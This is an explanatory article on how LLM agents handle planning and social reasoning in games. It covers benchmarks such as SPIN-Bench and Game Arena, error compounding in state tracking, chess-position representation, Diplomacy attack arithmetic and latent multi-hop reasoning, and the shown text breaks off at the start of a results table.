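# Planning and social reasoning in language-model agents: where and why play gets worse in harder games

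## How games test planning and social reasoning

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from text how to continue a text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, in which it receives a description of a situation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Researchers use games to test how well these agents plan and deal with other players. The rules of a game are fixed, so a program can check every move and determine the result without a human judge. Games also vary widely in complexity, from tic-tac-toe to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe and players spend much of their time bargaining.

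Agents tend to play worse as the game gets harder. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In tests from March 2025, it drew 70 percent of its tic-tac-toe games against a program that never makes a mistake, but lost every game of Connect Four and chess against strong programs. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, teams made up of copies of o1 scored lower than at least three quarters of human teams. The failures in chess and Hanabi may have little in common, since Hanabi requires working with partners and chess does not.

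### From a planning problem to a game

The simplest case has one agent, complete information and no luck. Computer scientists call it a planning problem and describe it with five things:

- a set of states S, where a state is everything that describes the position at one moment;
- a start state s₀;
- a set of goal states G;
- a set of actions A, each with conditions that must hold before the agent can take it;
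- a transition function T, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, written s′ = T(s, a).

A plan is a list of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in G, with every action legal when it is taken. Suppose block C lies on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. A robot arm holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Four actions reach the goal: lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A, and stack A on B. If a model's plan leaves out the second action, picking up A is illegal because the arm still holds C. A plan can also be legal throughout but fall short of the goal, for example by ending once the arm has picked up A. Researchers write such problems in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation, and a checking program can then run a proposed plan action by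 action and report either kind of error.

An opponent changes what counts as a solution. The next state now depends on a move that the player does not choose, so a fixed list of actions is of little use: the reply to the first may make the second illegal or foolish. The player needs a strategy, which is a choice for every position that could arise. Where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best result that a player can guarantee from state s is

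V(s) = max over own moves a of min over replies b of V(T(s, a, b)),

which means choosing the move whose worst reply does the least damage. A computer can work this out for tic-tac-toe by following every line to the end of the game. It cannot do so for chess, and chess engines instead search part of the way and estimate the rest.

In cooperative games, players share a goal but can still fail if their choices do not fit together. Two people who meet in a corridor both want to pass, but they block each other if they step to the same side, even though each step is sensible on its own. Partners therefore have to predict each other, and if they cannot talk freely, they have to infer intentions from moves.

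In a game with hidden information, a player does not know which state the game is in. A chess player can see the whole position, but a poker player with two cards in hand, before any shared cards appear, faces an opponent who could hold any of 1,225 hands (the ways to draw two cards from the other fifty). The player has to choose one action that does well against the likely hands, and can use the opponent's bets to judge which hands are likely by working out why someone would bet that way. The ability to work out what another player knows, believes or intends is called theory of mind. Negotiation depends on it even more. A message in Diplomacy affects the game only through what the other players come to believe and do, because it moves no piece and binds nobody.

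*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a public competition platform run by Kaggle, sorts its three games in much the same way. The table lists those games alongside the other tasks relevant here.

| Task | Players | Hidden from a player | Chance | Communication | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL planning | 1 | nothing | no | none | reach a goal |
| Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, chess | 2 | nothing | no | none | opposed |
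| Two-player poker | 2 | the opponent's cards | yes | none | opposed |
| Hanabi | 2 to 5 | its own cards | yes | limited hints | shared |
| Werewolf (find the secret killers) | 8 | other players' roles | yes | free talk | two opposed teams |
| Diplomacy | 7 powers | rivals' orders and intentions | no | free talk | mixed |

The same models do not lead in every game. In the tournaments that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran with models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at both chess and Werewolf but finished eighth of ten at poker, losing money over 180,000 hands. GPT-5.2 won at poker and came fourth of eleven at chess. Luck is a poor explanation for the poker results, given the number of hands and the fact that each deal was played twice, with the players swapping cards. The games seem to require different skills, which models have in different proportions, and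 not just more or less of the same skill.

### One turn of an LLM agent

A language model on its own has no board and keeps no record between calls. A separate program, called the harness, supplies the rules, the game state and any memory or tools, and handles illegal moves. One turn of three-player Hanabi shows how the model and the harness interact.

The harness writes the state out as text: the tokens left, the cards on the table, the other two players' hands, and what the player has learned about its own hand from hints. It adds a numbered list of legal actions and a request to think through the options in order. The model then writes its chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer, and ends with a short structured reply with a reason and the number of one action. The harness checks that the number is on the list, updates the state and sends the new state to the next player.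 If the number is not on the list, the harness asks again.

Game tests differ in nearly every design choice, including what information they give the model and how they handle illegal moves. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the model can request the board, request the legal moves or make a move, and an illegal move returns an error message with the move and the current position. The stricter chess harness in *Game Arena* sends the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, it returns only a notice that the move is invalid, and the model loses the game after three failed retries.

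These choices affect results considerably. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as the combination of a model and a harness, and reports that illegal moves accounted for 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in an earlier Kaggle chess competition. A harness that listed the legal moves would have let many of those games continue, though the model might still have lost them for other reasons. In the 2026 tournaments, the strongest Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five. Among models that needed many retries, only about 10 to 20 percent of them came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that models have memorised standard openings and struggle once the position is new. A chess result therefore reflects both how well a model knows which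 moves are legal and how well it chooses among them, and the harness determines how much of the first task is left to the model.

### Kinds of difficulty

"Harder" can mean at least five things, and three of them concern size.

The branching factor is the number of legal actions at a typical state. It is about 4 in tic-tac-toe, about 4 in Connect Four and about 35 in chess.

The state-action space is the set of all pairs of a reachable state and an action possible in it. Its size can differ greatly between games with the same branching factor, such as tic-tac-toe, which has on the order of 10³ positions, and Connect Four, which has about 10¹³. A person could memorize the right move for every position in tic-tac-toe, but not in Connect Four, let alone in chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions.

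The horizon is the number of steps or decisions between the start and the goal or the end of the game. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves and Connect Four at most 42. With b options at each of d turns, there are b to the power d lines of play, so a chess game of 80 single moves with about 35 options at each has about 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³. A long horizon is also hard when there are few possible positions. A token moving around a three-by-three grid has only nine, but someone following it in their head has to get every step right. At 99 percent accuracy per step, with independent errors, the chance of making no mistakes is 90 percent over ten steps and 37 percent over a hundred.

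The number of players and the amount of hidden information also affect how hard a game is. Each extra player adds another set of beliefs and plans to keep separate. In a negotiation, the number of relationships grows faster than the number of players, so seven powers form 21 pairs. Hidden information can make a game hard even when players have few actions to choose from. The opening turn of a three-player Hanabi game may offer 20 legal actions, fewer than a typical chess position, but the hard part is working out one's own cards and what a partner meant by a hint.

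These difficulties usually increase together, which makes a bad result hard to explain. Chess has a larger branching factor, a larger state-action space and a longer horizon than tic-tac-toe, so a model that plays tic-tac-toe well and chess badly could be failing for any of those reasons, or because it no longer tracks the pieces' positions correctly. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to vary one kind of difficulty while holding the others fixed, or test a single skill outside the game.

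### SPIN-Bench

Jianzhu Yao, Kevin Wang and colleagues released SPIN-Bench (Strategic Planning, Interaction and Negotiation) in March 2025 to test both planning and social reasoning. Its tests are in four parts, each adding something the previous one lacks.

The planning part has 1,280 PDDL tasks from 21 domains. Some domains involve moving through space (a warehouse puzzle, parcel delivery by truck and aeroplane), some involve doing things in the right order, and some involve managing limited resources. In one numerical domain, the agent has to trade until it holds at least $100.

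The board games are tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess. Models play them against one another and against solvers, which are conventional programs that play at or near the best possible level. The chess solver is Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human, used at five settings from 0 to 20. In the games between models, each of 14 models played every other, for a total of 91 pairings. Yao and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score between them. Each model started at 1,000, and the ratings are valid only within that group, so o1-preview's chess rating of 1,395, the highest in the table, can't be compared with a human player's rating. The models lost every game against Stockfish, even at its weakest setting, so those games couldn't be used to calibrate the ratings to an outside scale.

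The next game, Hanabi, has two to five players, all copies of one model (self-play). In Diplomacy, two to five agents divide the seven powers among themselves and play once with negotiation and once without.

The harness supplies the legal actions in every game, and in the board games a model forfeits only after ten illegal moves in a row within one turn. In Diplomacy, the harness also lists which regions border each other. Poor play is therefore harder to attribute to ignorance of the rules than it would be in *Game Arena*.

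### What the scores measure

SPIN-Bench reports two numbers for planning. Accuracy is the share of tasks for which the model found a valid plan. The N-step score gives more credit for long tasks:

N-step = sum over all tasks of (1 if solved, 0 if not) × (steps required) ÷ number of tasks.

On a test with five 4-step tasks and five 40-step tasks, a model that solves only the five short ones has an accuracy of 50 percent and an N-step score of 5 × 4 ÷ 10 = 2.0. If it also solves one long task, its accuracy rises to 60 percent and its N-step score triples to 6.0. A model that solved only one long task would score 4.0, twice as much as the model with five short successes. The score is therefore sensitive to a few long tasks and depends on how many the test contains. Despite its name, it does not count how many steps ahead a model can see.

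Dividing N-step by accuracy gives the average length of the tasks a model solved, as long as both numbers cover the same tasks. For o1, this is 16.09 ÷ 0.5859, or about 27 steps. GPT-4o, a model without the long chain of thought, solved fewer tasks, and their average length was about 7 steps (0.60 ÷ 0.0875).

SPIN-Bench's headline score averages ten columns, with Hanabi scores converted to percentages of the 25-point maximum. It excludes the N-step score. The table recalculates the average for o1 and two smaller OpenAI reasoning models.

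| Column (percent) | o1 | o3-mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tasks solved | 58.59 | 51.25 | 13.20 |
| Tic-tac-toe: draws against the solver | 70.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Connect Four: draws against the solver | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chess: draws against Stockfish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Connect Four: moves among the solver's best three | 83.1 | 74.2 | 87.0 |
| Chess: moves among Stockfish's best three | 45.9 | 52.8 | 36.5 |
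| Hanabi, 2 players | 65.6 | 35.2 | 27.2 |
| Hanabi, 3 players | 59.2 | 30.4 | 29.6 |
| Hanabi, 4 players | 59.2 | 35.2 | 45.6 |
| Hanabi, 5 players | 56.8 | 32.0 | 40.8 |
| Sum | 498.39 | 331.05 | 329.90 |
| Average | 49.8 | 33.1 | 33.0 |

Hanabi accounts for four of the ten columns and almost half of o1's total, while all 1,280 planning tasks together account for only one column. This is why o3-mini and o1-mini tie, although o3-mini solved nearly four times as many planning tasks. If planning, board games and Hanabi each counted for a third, o3-mini would lead o1-mini by 38 to 28.

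The chess and Connect Four columns are zero for every model on the list, so they can't be used to compare the models. The chess column wouldn't separate most humans either, since grandmasters also lose to Stockfish at full strength. In Connect Four, even a flawless model would have a draw rate of zero. Mathematicians solved the game in 1988, and the player who moves first wins with best play, so a flawless model would beat the solver when it moved first and lose when it moved second.

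The tic-tac-toe scores look noisy. They are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each model played ten games, and if so, the result of a single game can change a model's overall average by a full point. Even random play scores fairly high on Connect Four move quality, because a player choosing at random among seven open columns will pick one of the best three moves about 43 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which ranks last with an average of 13.1, gets 8 of those points from Connect Four move quality alone.

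Yao and colleagues left Diplomacy out of the average because few of the models played it well. That is a fair reason, but it means that the headline number doesn't measure negotiation, even though the benchmark has "negotiation" in its name. The separate columns are much more informative than the average, and a higher average is very weak evidence that one model "reasons socially" better than another.

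### The age of the results

The models in SPIN-Bench date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest on its leaderboard are o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, both from April 2025. The scores show what models could do then, so each failure needs retesting on newer models before anyone attributes it to language models in general.

Language models have become much better at chess. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a hobbyist leaderboard, rates old and new models on one scale. In November 2026, it rated GPT-4o at −53, o1 at 148 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, at 2,243. Random play is set at 400 on this scale, so o1 did worse than a program that picks its moves at random. About 7 percent of o1's first attempts were illegal, while the random program makes no illegal moves, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Gemini's rating is based on 13 games and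 could be off by 200 points in either direction, but that is small compared with its lead of more than 2,000 points over both older models.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimate ratings of 2,201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 2,730 for the median grandmaster on the chess site Lichess. General-purpose models have gone from hopeless to strong amateur play in about two years, but they remain well short of the best humans. The hobbyist leaderboard gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a similar rating of 2,178 with high reasoning effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol only 1,587 at the same effort. Bhaskar and colleagues use the scale for blitz games, while the leaderboard uses the one for slower games, and its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from 23 games. Even so, a difference of almost 500 points is a good reason to ask about the harness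 before trusting any single rating.

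## Tracking positions and facts over many steps

A player needs to know the position to choose a good move. The harness usually supplies the current position, but a model that thinks a few moves ahead has to update that position in its own reasoning, where no program checks the result. Working out the current state from a starting state and a list of changes is called state tracking.

In the simplest test, a model tracks a token on a grid. Suppose the token starts at (2,2), column first and row second, and the moves are right, up, up, left, up. It passes through (3,2), (3,3), (3,4) and (2,4) and ends at (2,5). A model that skips the second "up" places the token one row too low from then on, even if it applies every later move correctly.

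### How small errors add up

The compounding of independent errors follows a simple formula: at accuracy p per step, the chance of n correct steps in a row is p to the power n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task a model can complete. The length at which its success rate falls to s is

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 29 correct steps | Chance of 100 correct steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
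|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 75% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would let a model complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate. A model can therefore do almost perfectly on short tasks and very badly on long ones without lacking any particular skill.

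Real models sometimes do better than this formula predicts and sometimes worse. A model that writes out its steps can notice a mistake and go back. Two mistakes can also cancel, since a model that skips one "up" and later one "down" still ends on the right square. But accuracy per step may fall as a task goes on because the text gets longer, the state gets more complicated, or one error makes the next more likely.

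*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a test of the second possibility. ChatGPT's accuracy fell as the number of changes grew. When the experimenters left out the early changes and started the model in the state those changes would have produced, accuracy improved, so the complexity of the state could not explain the whole decline. The test used only 50 samples and an old model, but the method is good because it varies the number of steps without simplifying the final state.

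### SPIN-Bench's two tracking tests

Yao and colleagues used the token task to test whether the models planned poorly because they tracked positions poorly. They gave each model a starting square such as (2,2) and a list of moves, in 90 scenes of varying length. GPT-4o and o1-mini got worse as the lists grew, while o1 made no mistakes on lists of up to 29 moves. If the scenes were spread evenly between 1 and 29 moves, o1 applied about 1,350 moves without a visible error, which suggests an accuracy of at least 99.8 percent per move. The lists were too short to show at what length o1 would start making mistakes.

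The other test required no calculation. The model received a complete record of a plan, with every action and the state that followed it, and had to report the state at a given step. The experimenters varied the length of the record from 1 to 50 steps and the number of properties that actions could change, such as a ball's location. Again, o1 was the most consistent, ahead of GPT-4o and o1-mini. Errors here are failures to find the right line in a long text, not failures to update a position. Questions that require combining several such facts are harder still.

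The best 2026 models no longer fail at simple grid tracking. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) uses a similar test in which a model reads directions and gives the final coordinates, but "left" and "right" depend on which way the walker is facing. GPT-4o got 71 percent right on a flat grid and 84 percent in three dimensions. It often worked out the new heading correctly but then moved as if the walker had never turned. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 percent on both and also solved much longer walks with fractional steps and oblique turns.

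Gemini still had trouble when it had to follow a walk, pick out two structures from a single list of coloured blocks, and say where one stood relative to the other from the walker's point of view. The spatial terms in its answers overlapped with the correct ones by only 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. It sometimes mixed up similar shapes or confused "in front" with "behind", so losing track of the walk was only one possible source of error.

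### Carrying out a plan that is already given

When a model fails a long task, it may have chosen a bad plan or made a mistake while carrying out a good one. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the plan and all the facts it needed. The prompt contained a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned an integer from −99 to 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

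Models that answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, failed quickly, even though all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. The best of them, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95 percent per step would produce that result, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first step was well above that, so its accuracy fell as the task went on.

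To find out why, the experimenters edited the record of the model's earlier answers. In one version every earlier answer was correct, and in the others a chosen share was wrong. With a correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but got worse when the record contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

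Reasoning models did not show the effect. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3 was as accurate at turn 100 when the earlier answers in its prompt were all wrong as when they were all correct. This may be because training rewarded it for getting tasks right, or because it worked out each turn afresh without referring to its earlier answers. The second explanation has some support, since deleting old turns from the prompt also helped models without a thinking mode. Deleting old turns works when the latest total contains everything the model needs, but it would work poorly in Diplomacy, where a player needs to remember who promised what.

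It's less clear how often self-conditioning matters in practice. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of LLM agents and judged that something similar had happened in about 48 percent of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 33 percent in WebShop (online shopping) and 20 percent in GAIA (general assistant tasks). These are rough estimates, because it is often debatable whether a step in these tasks was a mistake.

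Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models lists of words and asked them to add up the numbers assigned to them. The longest list that GPT-5 could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time had 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. That is far more reliable than a turn of chess or Hanabi would require if each update were as easy as looking up a number and adding it. Mistakes in simple steps are therefore a weak explanation for bad play by recent reasoning models, though updating a chess position is harder than a single addition.

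Tracking errors can also look like planning errors to someone who sees only that a search failed. A program that searches for a solution keeps a list of states still to explore and has to recognise any state it has already visited. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports on small language models trained to write out such searches. In 24,000 responses, the models picked the wrong state to explore next only about 1 time in 10,000. In 3,602 of the 5,318 first errors, the model applied the right rule and reached the right state, but then mistook a new state for an old one or the reverse.

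### Why written steps matter

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes the whole text in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A model that has to answer immediately therefore has the same number of consecutive operations for a list of 5 moves as for a list of 5,000, and the longer list may need more than the network can perform. Researchers call this limited serial depth. If the model writes down each intermediate position, that position becomes part of its input, and the model can process the next move with another pass through all the layers.

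A network can take a shortcut on some lists. On an open grid, the token's final row is its starting row plus the number of "ups" minus the number of "downs", and a network can count those in parallel. The shortcut fails once the grid has walls, because whether a move succeeds then depends on where the token is. Addition can also be done in parallel, yet without written steps even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add the numbers for more than six words in one turn. The theoretical limit is therefore only part of the explanation, since models also fail at problems that their layers could in principle solve, presumably because they haven't learned how.

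Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, measured how writing out steps affects accuracy. They gave 18 models, none using a reasoning mode, short stories in which people gain, lose and hand over points, and asked for one person's final total. When the models could reply only with a number, they got 31.7 percent right after three to seven changes and 0.8 percent after 100, compared with 84.9 percent on single sums. Telling the models to write out the steps, and giving them room to do so, raised accuracy on problems with three to seven changes to 88.0 percent. The extra room helped little without the instruction.

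Some of the low scores come from answers that broke the format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran past the length limit on every problem with ten or more changes. But at 100 changes, 326 of the 360 answers were correctly formatted but wrong. The effect of length is clearer in GPT-5.2, which, without written steps, solved 56 of the 60 short problems but only 21 of 140 problems with 10 to 100 changes. Hou and colleagues asked for written steps only on the short problems, so their results don't show how much written steps help on longer ones.

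The difficulty of tracking depends on the kind of change as well as the number. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which contains up to 64,000 changes per problem. In its easier problems, each new value simply replaces an old one, so a model only has to look up the last line about a variable. Increments such as x = x + 5 are harder because every one affects the answer. Swaps are harder still because the model has to follow a value from one variable to another. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can track arbitrary swaps among five or more items over sequences of unlimited length. Chess moves resemble swaps more than replacements, since each one moves whatever is on one square to another.

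Experiments with small networks fit the theory. Transformers trained on StateBench problems with 8 to 256 changes did not fully learn to track swaps, even at the lengths they were trained on. Another type of network, which carries a running state from one piece of text to the next, did learn to track them.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on replacements. On increments and swaps, their accuracy fell as the problems grew, reaching chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text). Problems of that length contain hundreds or thousands of changes, far more than the 80 or so single moves of a chess game. These models can reason in writing, so the number of layers can't be the whole cause. A small error rate over thousands of steps would produce the same decline, and so would skipping steps when there are too many to write out.

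### The same position in another form

Tracking every move perfectly doesn't help a model that misreads the starting position. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested for this with pairs of chess positions that differ as text but have the same value. They took positions without pawns and rotated the board 180 degrees, keeping each piece's colour and the side to move. Pawns move in only one direction, so without them (and without castling) the rotation doesn't change who is winning. Six models scored both versions of 500 positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

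All six models failed. The most consistent one scored the two positions in a pair within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight, in only 10.6 percent of pairs. The models also returned no score for 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals. In 1,324 of those cases their responses called the position illegal or impossible, and in 818 the reason given was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

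Such errors suggest that the models misread the board before they could evaluate it. The experiment used FEN, a standard notation that lists the board row by row starting from Black's side. Black's king usually appears early in that list and White's late, but rotating the board reverses the order. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models have learned what FEN usually looks like and are less able to work out which piece is on which square. Illegal moves in unfamiliar chess positions could have the same cause.

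The models were more consistent under other changes. When Hu and colleagues replaced the FEN line with a plain description of where each piece stood, GPT-5.1 gave consistent scores for 97.4 percent of positions. When they reflected the board from left to right, models gave consistent scores for up to 76 percent of positions. The odd positions, which came from random play with the pawns removed afterwards, may also partly explain the rotation result. Five of the six models ran without reasoning. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed too, but one model from 2025 is little evidence about current reasoning models.

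Accuracy on mazes also depends on how the maze is written out. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, described each maze either as a list of connected squares or as a grid of characters, with # for walls. On mazes from 5×5 to 7×7, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the right path 80 to 86 percent of the time from the lists and 16 to 34 percent from the grids. Accuracy also fell as the mazes grew. The list states which squares connect, while the grid leaves the model to infer this from the position of each character. Game boards can also be written out in different formats, and the maze results suggest that the format can matter as much as the difficulty of the game.

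Results on spatial tasks with pictures are mixed. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra matches human performance in two-dimensional spatial reasoning (a score of 96.0), while visual logic puzzles leave more room for improvement. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests whether models can find the right spot on a computer screen from a spatial description. The best model, the older Claude Opus 4.7, scored 31 to 32 percent. People scored 96.9 percent, but on an easier version in which they chose between two candidates, so the real gap is probably smaller than these scores suggest. Most game tests describe the board in text, so such weaknesses mainly affect agents that play from a screen.

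## Combining several facts in one inference

A player sometimes has to combine several facts even when the board isn't changing. Researchers call this multi-hop inference if it takes two or more lookups, or hops, and each hop after the first depends on the result of the one before. Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two hops, first from the song to its performer, John Lennon, and then from Lennon to his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the intermediate answer, or bridge.

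To name the spouse of the person who performed *Imagine*, a model must first identify the performer and then use that answer to find the spouse. State tracking also chains steps, but in multi-hop inference like this the facts stay fixed and the chain is usually short, so small errors have less chance to add up. The hard part is picking the right facts and using each one to find the next.

### How attacks work in Diplomacy

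The Diplomacy board divides Europe into land provinces and sea areas, each of which can hold one unit. Armies move on land, and fleets move at sea and along coasts. All players write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring space, or support another unit in entering or defending a space that the supporting unit could also move into. Fleets can also carry armies across water.

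Each unit is worth 1 and each valid support adds 1, as Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* explains. An attack on an occupied province succeeds only if

attacking unit + its supports > defending unit + its supports.

If the two sides are equal, the attack "bounces" and no unit moves. An attack on a supporting unit cancels its support, even if the attack bounces. The exception is an attack from the province the support is aimed at, which cancels the support only if it drives the supporting unit out.

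Yao and colleagues print a sample position, from the end of the first game year, that shows how many facts a simple question can involve. France has armies in Picardy and Spain and a fleet in Portugal. England has fleets in Belgium and the English Channel and an army in Wales. Ignoring the units France is about to build, what can France attack, and with how much force?

| Fact needed | In this position |
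|---|---|
| Where France's units are | armies in Picardy and Spain, a fleet in Portugal |
| Where each unit can move | from Picardy: Belgium, Brest, Burgundy, Paris; from Spain: Gascony, Marseilles, Portugal; from Portugal: Spain, Mid-Atlantic Ocean |
| Which of those spaces another power holds | Belgium |
| Which units could support the defence | the English fleet in the Channel (the army in Wales is too far away) |
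| Force needed | 2 if Belgium gets no support, 3 if it does |

France can attack Belgium with a force of only 1, because its other two units don't border Belgium, so the attack would bounce. A second army in Burgundy would raise the force to 2, but the attack would still bounce if the English fleet in the Channel supported Belgium. If France also had a fleet in Brest, that fleet could attack the Channel. Its attack would bounce, 1 against 1, but would cancel the English support, and Belgium would fall by 2 to 1.

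### SPIN-Bench's questions about the board

Yao and colleagues had models answer factual questions about the board in the same reply as their orders. The questions fall into five categories: where the player's units are (unit), which spaces it controls (influence), which spaces border them (adjacent), which spaces it could attack this turn (attackable), and how many units each attack would need (attack analysis). The first three take one reasoning step and the last two take several.

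The answers are mostly lists, so the experimenters scored them with F1, which penalises both missing and extra items:

F1 = 2 × correct items listed ÷ (items listed + items in the right answer).

If the right answer has four provinces and a model lists three, two of them correct, its F1 is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57.

Nearly all the models did well on questions about units and adjacency but much worse on questions about attackable provinces and attack analysis. SPIN-Bench reports that the reasoning models o1 and o1-preview scored highest, but that their scores also dropped considerably on the multi-hop questions.

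The prompt lists every unit, every controlled province and the neighbours of the player's provinces, so a model can answer the first three kinds of question by copying. Only the last two require it to work anything out, so the questions don't cleanly compare one-hop with multi-hop inference. The drop shows that deriving an answer is harder than copying one, which is a much weaker finding than that models fail when they have to combine facts.

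The attack analysis question is also easier than the worked example above. The prompt requires only an estimate, because a player cannot know whether other powers will support the defence. The numbers in the sample answers are all 1 or 2, which would fit a simple rule of 1 for an empty province and 2 for an occupied one.

Some of the lost points may come from the prompt's wording. The prompt first describes an attackable province as one that belongs to another power, but elsewhere describes an attack as a move into a space where another power has a unit. In the sample position, Austria controls Budapest but has no unit there, so Budapest could be attackable under the first definition but not the second. A model that followed the second definition would lose points even if it reasoned correctly.

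One printed reply contains a mistake, though Yao and colleagues present it only as an example of the format. A model playing both Russia and Turkey lists Budapest as attackable and orders the Russian fleet in Rumania to move there. Budapest borders Rumania but has no coast, so a fleet cannot enter it, and none of the model's ten other units was next to it. The model correctly combined the unit's location with the border between the provinces, but it left out the type of unit. The prompt may have contributed, since it lists neighbouring provinces only by name and doesn't indicate which borders a fleet can cross.

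SPIN-Bench's public leaderboard leaves out Diplomacy, so the newer models listed there have no scores for these questions. There is much more recent evidence on multi-hop questions outside games.

### Why it helps to write down the bridge

A model with a chain of thought can write "the performer is John Lennon" and then look up his spouse. Without one, it must do both lookups in a single pass through its layers, which researchers call latent reasoning. On the usual account, the early layers find the bridge between the two facts, here Lennon, and the later layers use it to find the second fact. Suppose a network has 40 layers and can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers 10 to 20. If it doesn't identify Lennon until layer 25, it has already passed those layers and can't retrieve his spouse, even though the fact is stored in the network.

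In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for failures on two-hop questions by models that can answer each half separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes later studies of these models' internals, in which the higher layers often didn't use the answer to the first half even when the model had retrieved it correctly. However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers at all and proposes a process closer to intuition.

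Networks can learn latent reasoning, but they need a lot of training data to do it. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yuekun Yao, Du and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data grew exponentially. If each extra hop multiplied the data by ten, four-hop questions would take a hundred times as much data as two-hop questions.

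*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports similar trouble in much larger training runs. Models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on a trillion tokens of general text, had barely begun to answer two-hop questions about birth years without writing out the bridge. Most of their advantage over random guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Latent hops could still help a model that writes out its reasoning. If it can take two hops per written step, it can in principle reason twice as deeply in a chain of thought of the same length.

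### How many hops models manage without writing

It's hard to measure latent reasoning because a model can often guess the answer without the bridge. Many texts mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so a model could answer "Ono" without using the fact that Lennon performed the song. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test that leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models scored 80 percent at combining facts when the bridge was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year. Accuracy on "two-hop reasoning" therefore depends heavily on which questions are asked.

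Testing models on invented facts also rules out guessing. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (later *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*), Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained existing models, including GPT-4o, on fictional facts. Models that had learned that A leads to B and that B leads to C could not get from A to C without writing out their reasoning. Models seem to be much worse at combining facts from this added training than facts from their original training, so the result probably understates what they can do with ordinary knowledge.

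Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions that combine real facts in ways unlikely to appear in any text, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Models did better when the question was followed by a count from 1 to 300, which adds no information but gives the network more text positions to compute on.

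| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
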